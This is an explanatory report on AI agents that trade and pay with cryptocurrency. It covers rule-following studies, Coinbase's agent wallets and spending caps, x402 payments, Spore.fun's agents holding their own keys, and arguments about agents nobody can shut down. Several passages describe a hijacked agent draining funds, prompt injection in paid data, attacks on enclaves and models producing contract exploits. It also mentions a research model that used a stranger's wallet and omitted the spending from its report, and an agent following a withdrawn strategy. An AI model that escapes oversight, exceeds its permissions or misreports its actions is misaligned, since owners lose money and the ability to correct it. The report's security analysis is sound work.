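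Other models and rules gave less consistent results. *LiveMACE* (2026) scored five models on how well they followed their rules during a month of paper trading in crypto and stocks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max scored 0.63 and 0.61.

Asking a model to consider risk can fail to make its trading safer, even when it complies. Barton and colleagues had agents calculate how far the price could move before they lost their stake. The agents that stated this distance chose the same position sizes as before, and they lost their stake on 5.8 percent of positions, compared with 1.2 percent for agents that didn't state it. Replaying the trades with a fixed exit at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. This was the most effective change they measured, and it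 didn't depend on the model following instructions, but the fleet was still unprofitable.

Persistent memory can also cause errors by keeping an agent on instructions its owner has withdrawn. One agent in the fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, though losing money may have given them more to write about.

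The fullest study of rule-following is by Naja and colleagues, who work at Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents. They examined 2,627 positions that four of its agents closed between February and August 2026. About 18 percent were real orders on Hyperliquid, and the rest were simulated at live prices. Every position had a declared stop, a price at which the agent would accept its loss and get out. The researchers measured

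loss contained = 1 − (losses beyond the stops ÷ total losses)

Across all the agents, 97.5 percent of losses stayed within the stops. If a position with a 1 percent stop loses 1.2 percent, for example, only the extra 0.2 points count as beyond the stop. The agents also did not show the common human tendency to take bigger risks after losing.

Only part of this discipline came from the language models. The model chose the asset, the direction and the stop, and ordinary software, which the company calls the engine, closed the position when the price reached the stop. A fixed script with the same engine would presumably have scored about as well. The simulated positions were also easier to close on time than real ones, because in a falling market there may be no buyer at the stop price. Naja and colleagues are open about this division of labour and say that they do not claim unsupervised autonomy.

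Discipline did not guarantee a profit either. To break even, an agent has to win a large enough share of its trades:

break-even share = average loss ÷ (average win + average loss)

The busiest agent gained 1.14 percent on a typical winning trade and lost 0.92 percent on a typical losing one, so it needed to win 44.7 percent of its trades to break even. It won 42.5 percent of its 1,507 trades and slowly lost money while obeying its rules. Another agent needed to win 46.1 percent and won 55.1 percent, but it made only 178 trades, in a market with one fall and one recovery.

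People also intervened, or changed the system, more often than the word "agent" might suggest. About 12 percent of positions closed because of account corrections, exchange events or the end of a run, rather than the agent's own exit rules. From 13 to 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration setting switched off the engine's stops and profit targets. The models could still declare a stop for each position, but the engine would not enforce it.

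## Coinbase's agent wallets: limiting what an agent may spend

A stop limits the loss on one position, while a spending limit on the wallet can cover any payment the agent makes. Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, offered several products in 2026 that let an AI assistant handle its user's money, and the limits work differently in each.

### Who holds the key, and who approves

Coinbase for Agents launched on 11 June 2026. It connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to the customer's Coinbase account, where the assistant can trade cryptocurrencies, US stocks and futures. Coinbase holds the private keys. The agent only has permission to use the account, and Coinbase checks that permission on every call. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) reports that customers choose how much to delegate, from a single recommendation to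 a strategy that the agent runs alone. In its launch post, Coinbase described an agent that manages idle funds "without the constant manual oversight" and compared the product to a gift card.

The gift card comparison was premature, because customers could not yet set exact limits on trade size and spending. Their main protection was to give the agent a separate portfolio with little money in it. Customers can now set a maximum for each order and for all orders in any 24 hours, and Coinbase refuses any order that would exceed either limit. Orders are uncapped unless the customer sets a limit. The agent can't withdraw funds, but it can pay selected data suppliers up to 5 USDC at a time.

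Whether a person sees an order before it is placed depends on the assistant. In Coinbase's tests, Claude asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version would place. A new model could behave differently, so the assistant's behavior is a much weaker safeguard than a limit enforced by Coinbase's servers.

Coinbase also offers agentic wallets, which hold an agent's money separately on Base, the blockchain Coinbase developed. The private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, and the owner can cap spending per transaction and per session, according to Financial IT's *Coinbase Unveils ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Agents*. The agent can pay without asking as long as it stays within the caps. One version, described in Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet*, can send USDC to any Ethereum address. Another,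 described in Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet MCP Tools*, can pay only services that use x402, a protocol for paying through a web request. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* reported that agents could now receive, transfer and spend funds on the network, but it didn't explain who held the keys or approved the payments.

Wallet MCP, by contrast, requires a person's approval for every transaction. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside tools. According to Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, the assistant prepares a transfer or trade and gives the user a link, which the user opens in Coinbase Wallet to review and sign the transaction. The product appears to be a renamed Base MCP, because its server address and instruction files still use the old name. Base MCP launched in May 2026, according to Fortune's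 *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026). Base's *Approval Mode* says that other modes may follow.

| | Coinbase for Agents | Agentic wallet | Wallet MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the key | Coinbase | Coinbase | The user's wallet |
| What the agent can do alone | Trade within any limits; buy data for up to 5 USDC at a time | Pay within the caps | Read balances and prepare transactions |
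| What needs approval | The initial connection; single orders only if the assistant asks | Nothing within the caps | Every transfer, trade, signature and contract call |

Reports that Wallet MCP requires manual approval and that Coinbase for Agents does not need constant oversight are both right because they describe different products.

### Prompts, servers and smart accounts

A user of Coinbase for Agents can tell the agent to spend no more than 1 USDC on research. Coinbase warns that its servers don't enforce such an instruction as a session budget. The model will probably follow it, but a web page or a false memory could lead it to spend more. The limits on orders are more reliable because Coinbase checks them after the model decides what to do, and the agent can't change them.

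A spending limit kept on a company's server still depends on that company and on the security of the customer's login. An intruder who got into the account settings could presumably raise the limit, much as AIXBT's attacker used the operator's control panel. Outsiders also can't check what the limit is.

A smart account puts the rule on the blockchain. Under ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for these accounts, the agent signs a request called a user operation. A service called a bundler submits it to a shared smart contract, the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls the account's code to check whether the request is valid and, if it is, has the account execute it. Developers can use smart accounts to enforce spending limits, lists of permitted recipients and session keys, according to *AI agents*, a page on the Ethereum website.

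A session key is a temporary key with limited permissions. The owner keeps the main key away from the agent, perhaps on a phone, and registers a session key with terms such as "USDC only, $200 a day, these two recipients, for one week". The agent signs its requests with the session key. The account rejects any request that breaks the terms, even if an attacker has deceived the model.

The owner can revoke a session key by sending a transaction from the main key, and the revocation takes effect once a block includes that transaction. Expiry is useful because it ends the key's access even if the owner never notices a problem. In Coinbase for Agents, the owner revokes access in the account's security settings. Deleting the chat or the agent's instruction files does not revoke it. Setting a spending limit of zero pauses new orders without disconnecting the agent.

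| Where the rule is | If an attacker deceives the model | If a thief copies the agent's key or login | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Can fail | Fails | Anyone who can edit or override the instructions |
| Agent's own software | Holds | Fails | Operator, or an intruder on the machine |
| Company's server | Holds | Holds | Company or account owner |
| Smart account | Holds | Holds | Whoever has the main key |

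The last two rows assume the agent has only restricted access. If the operator gives it the main key or the owner's full login, the limits offer little protection. A mistake in a smart account's code is also a risk, because the blockchain will enforce the faulty rule as written.

### A hijacked agent with $10,000

Suppose an attacker takes control of an agent that has access to $10,000 in USDC. With a working daily cap,

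largest loss = the smaller of (balance) and (daily cap × allowances used)

Without a cap, the attacker can take all $10,000 in one transaction. With a cap of $200 a day, the loss is at most $600 if the owner discovers the attack after three daily allowances. If the cap is only in the prompt, the attacker can still take $10,000.

If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight, an attacker can spend three days' allowance in little more than 24 hours. An attacker who starts at 11:50 p.m. on Monday can spend $200 immediately, $200 on Tuesday and $200 just after midnight on Wednesday, for a total of $600. A cap on any 24-hour period, the kind Coinbase uses for orders, would allow only $400 in that time. With that cap and a session key that expires after a week, the loss can't exceed $1,400, even if nobody notices the attack.

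A list of permitted recipients can reduce the loss further. If the agent may pay only one data supplier, a transfer to the attacker fails. The attacker could still make the agent waste $600 on data, but would gain nothing unless they were connected to the supplier. The owner has to keep the list where the agent can't edit it.

The list helps less if it includes an exchange contract. Many exchange contracts let the caller name the address that receives the purchased tokens. The hijacked agent could spend $200 on ETH each day and have the exchange send it to the attacker. The list wouldn't block this, because the payment goes to a permitted contract. To prevent it, the account has to check that each call names the account itself as the recipient. The account also needs to enforce a minimum price or a list of permitted tokens. Otherwise, the agent could buy a worthless token that the attacker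 created.

Token approvals can bypass a cap that counts only transfers. An approval moves no money itself but lets another address take tokens later, as in the Aave repayment. Under such a cap, the agent could approve the attacker to take all $10,000 without any of it counting toward the cap. The attacker would then collect the money in a separate transaction that doesn't run the smart account's code.

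| Controls on the account | Most the attacker can take before discovery |
|---|---|
| None, or a cap in the prompt | $10,000 |
| $200 daily cap that covers all spending | $600 |
| The same cap, and only an honest supplier on the list | $0, though the agent can waste $600 |
| The same cap, and an exchange that can send tokens anywhere | $600 |
| $200 cap on transfers, with unrestricted approvals | $10,000 |

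Coinbase for Agents blocks withdrawals, which prevents the simplest theft. A hijacked agent could still lose money through bad trades, for example by buying a thinly traded token from the attacker at an inflated price. The order limits would slow these losses, but they don't cover conversions between currencies or orders that close an existing position, and they leave out fees. A market order can also cost more than the estimate Coinbase checks against the limit.

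### Paying through a web request

Websites use numbered codes to report the result of a request, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's technical standard reserved another code, 402 or "Payment Required", in 1997, but there was no practical way to make such small payments, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Coinbase put it to use in May 2025 with x402. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, describes the sequence:

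1. The agent requests something from a server, such as market data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request with it attached.
4. A service called a facilitator verifies the authorisation, broadcasts the payment and pays the gas.

The server then returns the data. The agent doesn't need an account with the supplier, and it doesn't need any ETH because the facilitator pays the gas. The low cost makes very small purchases practical. In FintecDaily's example of a $0.03 payment, a card fee could exceed the price, while a USDC payment on Base costs less than a cent to settle.

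Coinbase warns that a successful payment doesn't guarantee usable data. If a request times out, the agent should retry with the same identifying key, because retrying with a new key could set aside the money twice. A paid response may also contain prompt injections, so Coinbase tells Wallet MCP users not to follow instructions to send funds or reveal secrets that appear in one.

Each product limits these payments differently. In Coinbase for Agents, the 5 USDC maximum applies to each payment, and users can set a lower maximum for each request. Neither limits daily spending, so 100 payments could cost 500 USDC unless another account control stops them. Wallet MCP checks the price against a maximum, then requires the user to approve every paid request by signing. Coinbase acknowledges that this is better suited to larger purchases.

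### 138 million payments, but by whom?

The most widely reported usage figure comes from a report on North America that the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis published on 14 October 2026. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis counted a running total of about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. According to FintecDaily, more than 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents, and the most common size was 1 to 10 cents. The largest category was payments for using AI models.

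FintecDaily puts the total, including Solana and other blockchains, at more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million, an average of roughly 30 cents each. The average is higher than the typical payment because a few large payments account for most of the money. Roy reports in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that payments above $1 made up 95 percent of the value in an earlier Chainalysis analysis.

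Roy reports that x402 passed 100 million transactions on Base within nine months of its launch, an average of at least 11 million a month. The next 38 million took about seven months, or between 5 and 6 million a month. These totals suggest that the growth has not been exponential, although Chainalysis' head of research, Eric Jardine, told Grigera Naón that it was likely to be.

None of these figures shows that an agent made the payments. Chainalysis chose x402 because Coinbase designed it for agents, but scripts can use it too, and x402 payments are as hard to attribute as trades. Dune's *Agentic payments*, documentation for a widely used blockchain dataset, likewise classifies payments as "agentic" based on the protocol they use.

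Hodge, who works at the analytics company TRM Labs, tried to estimate the agents' share. Hodge started with $52.7 million across 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon, then removed payments from addresses to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million that looked like real commerce.

Hodge applied two tests to the remainder. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either more than one seller or an entry in a public registry of agents. The agents' share since May 2025 was 7.5 percent, or about $1.9 million, under the looser test and 0.6 percent, or about $154,000, under the stricter one.

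This range is only a rough guide. Hodge points out that an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price would fail both tests because it would look like a script. A script whose prices vary could pass the looser test. Still, the analysis is good evidence that much x402 activity isn't ordinary commerce. A separate estimate by Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis Analytics, supports this conclusion. According to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, reports put x402 volume at $24 million over one 30-day period, but Shin found only $3 million on-chain, and $1.6 million after removing people trading with themselves.

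Chainalysis also reports that the median time from a wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and that around 90 percent of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71 percent a year earlier. If owners top up their wallets in small amounts, the balance limits the possible loss. Automatic top-ups would weaken this protection, because a thief could take each new deposit as it arrived.

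### Registries of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for on-chain registries that could help a buyer or seller decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent. According to *AI agents*, contributors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote it, and the registries are available on 16 networks. There are three:

| Registry | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A lasting identifier for the agent | Whether the registrant is telling the truth about who owns it |
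| Reputation | Feedback in a standard format | Whether the feedback comes from real customers |
| Validation | Requests for independent checks of the agent's work | Whether work that nobody checked was sound |

An independent check could use a secure enclave, a cryptographic proof that a particular model ran, or someone who repeats the work with a deposit at stake. Such a check is stronger evidence than feedback, which one person could fabricate by paying their own agent from several addresses. The self-payments that Hodge removed show that such transactions are easy to make, though some may have been innocent tests.

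Registration is voluntary, and Hodge found that most participants in x402 don't register. Coinbase also describes a plugin that can transfer an identity to a new owner, who could then presumably benefit from the previous owner's good reputation. Even an agent with an honest history could later be hijacked by an attacker. Users therefore still need a spending limit, even if a registry helps them choose whom to pay.

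### What limits and approvals cost

A low spending cap can stop an agent from doing its job. The agent in the earlier loan example needed to repay $2,400 when ETH fell to $1,600. With a cap of $200 a day, this would take 12 days, and the loan might be liquidated first. Liquidation at an ETH price of $1,490 would cost the borrower about $300, half as much as the $600 theft the cap was meant to contain. A smart account could solve this with a separate, higher limit for repaying the owner's loan.

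Coinbase's order limits similarly never block an agent from cancelling an order or closing a position, so a customer's cap can't keep the agent in a losing trade. But this also allows a hijacked agent to close good positions at a bad time.

Waiting for approval puts urgent loan repayments at risk, as ChainClaw's previews do. Delaying ordinary trades probably costs less on average, since Wang and Barton and colleagues found little sign that agents' trades beat the market. But the owner of a profitable agent would miss some good trades, and an acceptable price may no longer be available by the time the owner answers.

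Approving every payment is impractical when an agent makes many small ones. An agent that buys 500 pieces of data a day at 2 cents each spends only $10, but an owner who takes ten seconds to check each payment would need 83 minutes to approve them all. Many people would start approving payments without reading them, which causes delay without adding protection. Careless approvals also weakened the defence in Motwani's memory tests.

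Even careful users can make mistakes. Coinbase shows users all the calls in a transaction before they sign, but few people can read contract calls, and a lookalike address is easy to miss. One signature can also cover several calls. This is useful for repaying a loan because the token approval and the repayment either both succeed or both fail, but it gives the user more to check at once.

For most agents, requiring approval for only some payments would work better than requiring it for all or none. The owner of the data-buying agent could allow $10 a day for listed suppliers and require approval for a new supplier or a larger payment. Routine purchases would go through without delay, and a hijacked agent could waste only $30 over three daily allowances without approval. The owner would get few enough requests to read each one properly, though wrongly approving a large payment could still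 cost far more than $30.

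## Spore.fun: agents that hold their own keys

With all of Coinbase's agent wallets, a customer or a company keeps the main key and can take the money back. In Spore.fun, an experiment that opened in December 2024, the agents held their own private keys. They ran inside secure enclaves, so even the people who launched them could not read the keys, at least in principle. The agents had to pay for their own computing by issuing tokens, and the successful ones could create new agents.

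### A key that the operator can't read

A processor with a secure enclave encrypts part of the computer's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The program in the enclave can read its own data, but the operating system, other programs and the machine's administrator can read only scrambled bytes. When an agent's software first starts in the enclave, it generates a random number to use as a private key, computes the matching address and sends only that address outside. The operator can send money to the address but can't sign transactions from it.

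The key also has to survive a restart. The enclave can save an encrypted copy that only the same code on the same chip can open. Or a key management service running in enclaves can send the key to any machine that proves it is running approved code. The second method lets the agent move to another host, but somebody has to decide which code to approve.

The proof comes from remote attestation, which works like this:

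1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it into the enclave.
2. The program adds its wallet address and a random number from the person checking.
3. The processor signs all of this with an attestation key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The person checking verifies the signature and compares the hash with one computed from the published code.

Changing a single line of the program changes the hash, and the random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. The signed report includes the wallet's address, so it ties the wallet to a particular program, which an ordinary blockchain signature can't do.

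Attestation doesn't show that the code is good or that the agent's memories are true. If the program sends its questions to a language model on another company's servers, the hash doesn't cover that model. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes newer graphics processors that have their own enclaves and can run the model under the same protection.

### Whom users still have to trust

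An enclave keeps the key secret, but four parties can still interfere with the agent:

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a false attestation key, or leave a flaw in the chip |
| Host | Cut the power or network, delete the disk, or attack the hardware |
| Model provider | Close the account, withdraw the model or change its answers |
| Whoever can update the code | Approve a version that releases the key or spends the money |

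*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which proposes tying an agent's identity to cryptographic proofs, says that trust in Spore.fun's agents depends on the hardware vendor. It lists a broken enclave and poisoned memory as the remaining weaknesses.

Researchers have broken enclaves several times. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported an attack named TEE.Fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, placed a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a report that a program is running in an enclave when it isn't. CyberInsider reports that the affected software included a toolkit from Phala, the company behind Spore.fun.

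The attack needs physical access and administrator's rights. A host has both, unlike a remote thief. This is a serious weakness for networks such as Phala's, where independent owners rent out their machines and the enclave is supposed to remove the need to trust them.

Hu and colleagues point out that a model provider can halt an agent at once by banning an account or retiring a model. An agent can avoid this by using a model with downloadable weights, provided it can pay for the hardware. One developer they interviewed expected most current agents to collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or outside services.

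### The rules of the experiment

Marvin Tong, Phala's founder, developed Spore.fun with the Phala team. His launch text, *Love Death Robots* (Tong, 2024), described it as a place where agents would breed, mutate and evolve without human intervention. The agents ran on ElizaOS inside Phala's enclaves.

When an agent was created, it issued a token on Pump.fun, a site for creating tokens on the Solana blockchain. It created its own X login inside its enclave and posted on X to attract buyers. Its treasury was meant to pay its enclave's rent. The agent could reproduce if its token reached a fully diluted valuation of $500,000. This valuation is the latest price multiplied by the maximum number of tokens, so a token with a supply of one billion would need to reach $0.0005.

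An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says its remaining money went to a communal treasury, but *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) says the money went back to the parent agent.

To create a child, the software copied the parent's settings and changed some at random, so a child might post more often than its parent or have a different style of prompt. The language model stayed the same. The child then got its own wallet and token, and the process started again. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* adds that the parent's token holders voted on proposals for the children's purpose and characteristics.

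This differs from how an ElizaOS agent adapts, which is by accumulating memories. No single agent has to learn anything, because the market removes agents whose tokens don't sell and the others pass on their settings. But the rule favours whatever raises a token's price, so an agent could succeed by being entertaining, or by launching in a good week, and still be bad at managing money.

### One survivor out of fourteen

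Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025, about 94 percent of them replies. They also traced the agents' tokens and transactions on Solana and interviewed two of the core developers for an hour each. The study is therefore a good record of what the original agent wrote and when tokens appeared, but it relies heavily on the developers' accounts of why things happened.

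| Generation | Agents | Alive on 18 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First (the original agent) | 1 | 1 |
| Second (Adam and Eve) | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 6 | 0 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 |

All 13 descendants were gone within five months of the launch. The original agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

The agents raised money mainly by promoting their tokens with memes, price announcements and answers to replies. Speculators bought the tokens of Adam and Eve almost immediately, and so did "snipers", the bots and traders who watched the parents' public wallets for signs of a new launch. Snipers bought the cheap early supply in the same block as the launch, which left later buyers with worse prices and the new agent with little trading in its token.

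The developers first responded by spreading the money over seven candidate tokens and keeping the one that snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers complained because they could end up holding one of the other six. The next version created candidates one at a time, dropped any with suspicious early purchases, and announced the address only when the buying looked normal. The developers wrote these defences and the agents didn't evolve them through mutation, although Hu and Rong describe the process as an evolutionary arms race.

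The study also confusingly says that the snipers wiped out Generation 1, although it counts the original agent, which survived, as the first generation. Perhaps "Generation 1" here refers to early attempts to launch child tokens.

There were too few descendants to tell whether the inherited settings helped. Most agent tokens also rose and fell together that winter, so a later generation could have had better settings and still failed because buyers had lost interest. Hu and Rong conclude that the run was short and did not demonstrate open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new forms that researchers in artificial life hope to reproduce.

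It is unconfirmed whether any Spore.fun agent was still running in late 2026. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) described the project in the present tense that August, but its evidence is the 2025 study. The Grid's directory entry, *Spore*, lists the project as "Active" without a date. Trading in the original token would be weak evidence, because a token can keep trading after its agent stops. A new attestation report that included a random number chosen the same day would be much stronger evidence.

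### What the agents decided

Adam and Eve had identical settings and the same language model, but they reacted differently when a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their offspring's "DNA". Adam posted that it wanted no features for human interaction in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the different conversations that had built up in the two agents' memories, and call it a form of cultural speciation.

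That is a lot to conclude from two agents, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Adam and Eve might have disagreed even with identical memories. To separate the effect of memory from chance, the researchers would have needed to ask copies with each set of memories the same question many times. They accept that the divergence can't be reproduced exactly, and that the posts were model outputs, not signs of conscious intent.

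The agents expressed preferences in their posts, but these had no effect until Tong wrote them into rules. Adam's line would launch tokens quickly with no protection from snipers, and most would presumably die. Eve's would accept human proposals, cap individual contributions and reserve fixed shares of the treasury for running costs and other uses.

| What happened | What determined it |
|---|---|
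| Wording of posts, and Adam's and Eve's preferences | The model, its prompt, the agents' memories and chance |
| Issuing a token, the $500,000 target and the deadline | Designers |
| Defences against snipers | Developers |
| Which agents reproduced | Token buyers, through the price |
| Children's characteristics | Random changes, token holders' votes and Tong's two sets of rules |
| Access to an audience | X |

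X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools. In April 2025 it introduced a policy that let it suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. The original agent averaged about 140 posts a day, far below the limit, but a suspension would have cut it off from its buyers.

Strangers affected the agents' memories too. The software saved every reply and mention to the enclave, and some users repeated an insult until the agent started repeating it. A developer told Hu and colleagues that other users flooded the agent's feed with posts about "Betty's token" until it treated the token as its own.

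### How long the money lasts

An agent that spends more than it earns can run for

days = balance ÷ (daily spending − daily income)

Suppose an agent has $3,000, spends $40 a day on computing, model calls and transaction fees, and earns $25. It loses $15 a day, so it lasts 200 days. These figures are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is:

| Balance | Daily spending | Daily income | Days left |
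|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $40 | $25 | 200 |
| $3,150, after a $150 donation | $40 | $25 | 210 |
| $3,000 | $40 | $10 | 100 |
| $1,500, after its tokens lose half their value | $40 | $25 | 100 |
| $3,000 | $40 | $40 | No limit |

An agent that holds its savings in its own token has to sell tokens to pay the rent, which pushes down the price. On Spore.fun, a low price could terminate the agent even if it still had money in its wallet.

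In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reserve that term for systems that can sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. An agent funded by donations would not qualify. One funded by token sales might, but the income is fragile because the agent has to keep finding new buyers. Payment for a useful service would be a sounder basis.

The budget also leaves out human labour. *OpenLife* (2026) deployed six agents that had to earn their continued operation. The researchers didn't direct the agents from day to day, but they created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. If the agent in the example had to pay somebody $100 a month for such help, its money would last about 164 days instead of 200.

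When an agent runs out of money, the host stops the program, but the wallet's address still exists on the blockchain and can receive funds. If the encrypted key and memory survive, somebody can pay the rent and restart the same code so the agent can carry on. Hu and Fangting write that an agent can therefore go bankrupt but not die, and that anyone could revive it decades later.

Their work is speculative design, and "decades" is optimistic. A key that only one processor can decrypt is lost when that processor fails, and an unpaid host may delete the disk. After a deposit arrives, a person or another program still has to notice it and start the computer. If the key survives without the memory, the restarted agent has money but no record of what it was doing, which is roughly how Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens. Self-destruction can be final if the software erases every copy of the key,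 though a developer told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent will never start again.

### Protection from the operator, and its price

Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed agents like these, and analysed ten public talks and panels, to find out why people want them. The main motive was distrust of whoever would otherwise hold the money. One developer said buyers trust such an agent because a person without the key can't dump its tokens on the market. Another saw an enclave as the only way to assure depositors that nobody had built in a back door. Others wanted agents that no single company could censor, or that would keep carrying out a group's policy after its members had moved on.

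The first reason is valid but limited. If AIXBT's wallet had been in an enclave, an intruder in the dashboard could not have copied its key, but could still have ordered a transfer if the code accepted orders from the dashboard. An enclave also protects only the agent's own holdings, so founders and early buyers who hold the same token in ordinary wallets can still sell whenever they like.

Another developer made the weaker argument that AIs don't trick people as humans do. One counterexample is the OpenAI research model that used a stranger's test wallet and left the spending out of its report. Most interviewees build or sell this technology, so the study is better evidence of what attracts them to it than of how well the agents serve depositors.

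The drawback is that the operator may be unable to correct a mistake. Suppose a bug makes an agent send its customers ten times what it owes them. The operator of an ordinary agent can stop it, use the key to move the remaining money, and install a repaired version. If the agent runs in an enclave and nobody can approve new code, the operator can at best persuade the host to switch it off. That stops the losses but also locks up the remaining money.

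Spore.fun's developers kept some control. One told Hu and colleagues that they had added a kill switch, which stopped an agent after its market value had fallen for two weeks. *Spore in the Wild* also says that the developers could end any agent at will. But *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) says that the original developers can neither terminate the agents nor access their keys. The earlier accounts are more credible because they draw on interviews with the developers, and the 2026 paper doesn't mention the kill switch. The claim about the keys could still be true, because the developers could stop an agent without having access to its keys.

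The enclave's key management service can require a single person, several people or a vote of token holders to approve new code. If the operator alone can approve it, depositors must again trust the operator not to install a version that reveals the key. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder but also slows repairs. A mandatory delay before each update would give depositors time to read the new code and withdraw, but a bug would keep costing them money in the meantime.

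## The warning about unstoppable agents, and the doubts

Spore.fun's developers kept the power to shut down their agents, but Marino and Juels (2026) worry about agents that nobody can shut down. Their position paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, first posted in July 2025, argues that cryptocurrencies and smart contracts let agents cause kinds of harm that they could not cause with an ordinary bank account.

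### From four properties to three harms

Their running example is an agent whose owner tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent does so by launching a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. If the scheme used a bank account, the bank could identify the customer, freeze the account and perhaps reverse some payments. Marino and Juels single out four properties of blockchains that get in the way:

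| Property | Meaning | Effect on the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank or government stands between the sender and the ledger | Nobody can block the payments |
| Immutability | Nobody can edit past transactions or contract code | Victims get no refunds, and the contract keeps running |
| Pseudonymity | Accounts have addresses instead of names | Investigators struggle to link the contract to the agent |
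| Trustless transactions | A contract pays automatically once somebody meets its conditions | The agent can hire helpers who have no reason to trust it |

Three new kinds of harm follow. Sovereignty and immutability lead to what Marino and Juels call "autonomy", harm that nobody can prevent or undo. Pseudonymity leads to "anonymity", harm that nobody can trace to a particular agent or even tell apart from harm done by a person. Trustless transactions lead to "automaticity", where an agent uses contracts to recruit suppliers and accomplices. These contracts could keep paying them, and taking victims' money, long after the agent had stopped.

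The premises are too strong as stated. Marino and Juels write that nobody can ever freeze an account, but later note that the issuers of USDC and Tether can freeze funds. They also acknowledge that some contracts have "escape hatches" and that Ethereum's users have rolled back its history at least once. The argument works best for an agent that holds ether or bitcoin and uses contracts without an administrator. Marino and Juels reply that criminals already get around such controls, for example by using exchanges that barely check identities, and that an agent could learn to do the same.

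### Which harms need an independent agent

Marino and Juels trace harm to mistakes by the agent, misuse by bad actors, and misalignment, in which the agent pursues something its developers did not intend. In most of their examples, the agent could do the damage while its operator still had full control.

| Harm | What is enough to cause it | What an independent agent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person | A careless operator, as with Lobstar Wilde | Nobody could repair the agent before its next mistake |
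| Fraudulent contract | A person with no agent at all | The agent could launch a new contract whenever wallets blocked the old one |
| Theft from a faulty contract | An operator who sets a model to search for flaws | The stolen money could pay the agent's own bills |
| Money laundering | A malicious operator | Police would have nobody to arrest |
| Reward for committing a crime | A person, a contract and a source of news | The offer could outlast any human interest in it |

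The last row comes from *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the June 2026 survey by IC3, a research consortium on cryptocurrencies and smart contracts. The survey describes human criminals who use a contract to pay each other without having to trust each other. The contract would need to reach a language model through an oracle to judge from news reports whether the crime had taken place, so the oracle's provider could refuse the request. But the provider would have to know what the question was for, and a question about a news story usually looks harmless.

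There is some measured evidence that AI models can steal from faulty contracts. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, quotes Anthropic's summary of a test on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced exploits worth a combined $4.6 million in simulation on the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended.

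That figure comes from contracts with known flaws. The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, which is closer to what a thief would face. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. So in late 2025, searching at random for contracts to rob roughly broke even. These models are now a year old and much stronger ones have come out, so the return has probably improved. But developers can run the same search on their own contracts before anyone deposits money.

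Researchers ran all of these tests, and a thief could run the same models from a laptop. Independence mainly makes harm harder to stop, and it matters more for some causes of harm than for others. An operator who can shut an agent down will presumably do so when it makes mistakes or pursues the wrong goal. A malicious operator won't, so stopping misuse requires someone else to be able to shut the agent down, whether or not it is independent.

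### The research they ask for

According to Marino and Juels, an agent can come to use a blockchain because its developers give it a wallet or because it works out for itself how to use public software libraries. Marino and Juels therefore want researchers to test all agents for the ability to use blockchains, and also to test for harmful tendencies in agents that are about to receive a wallet.

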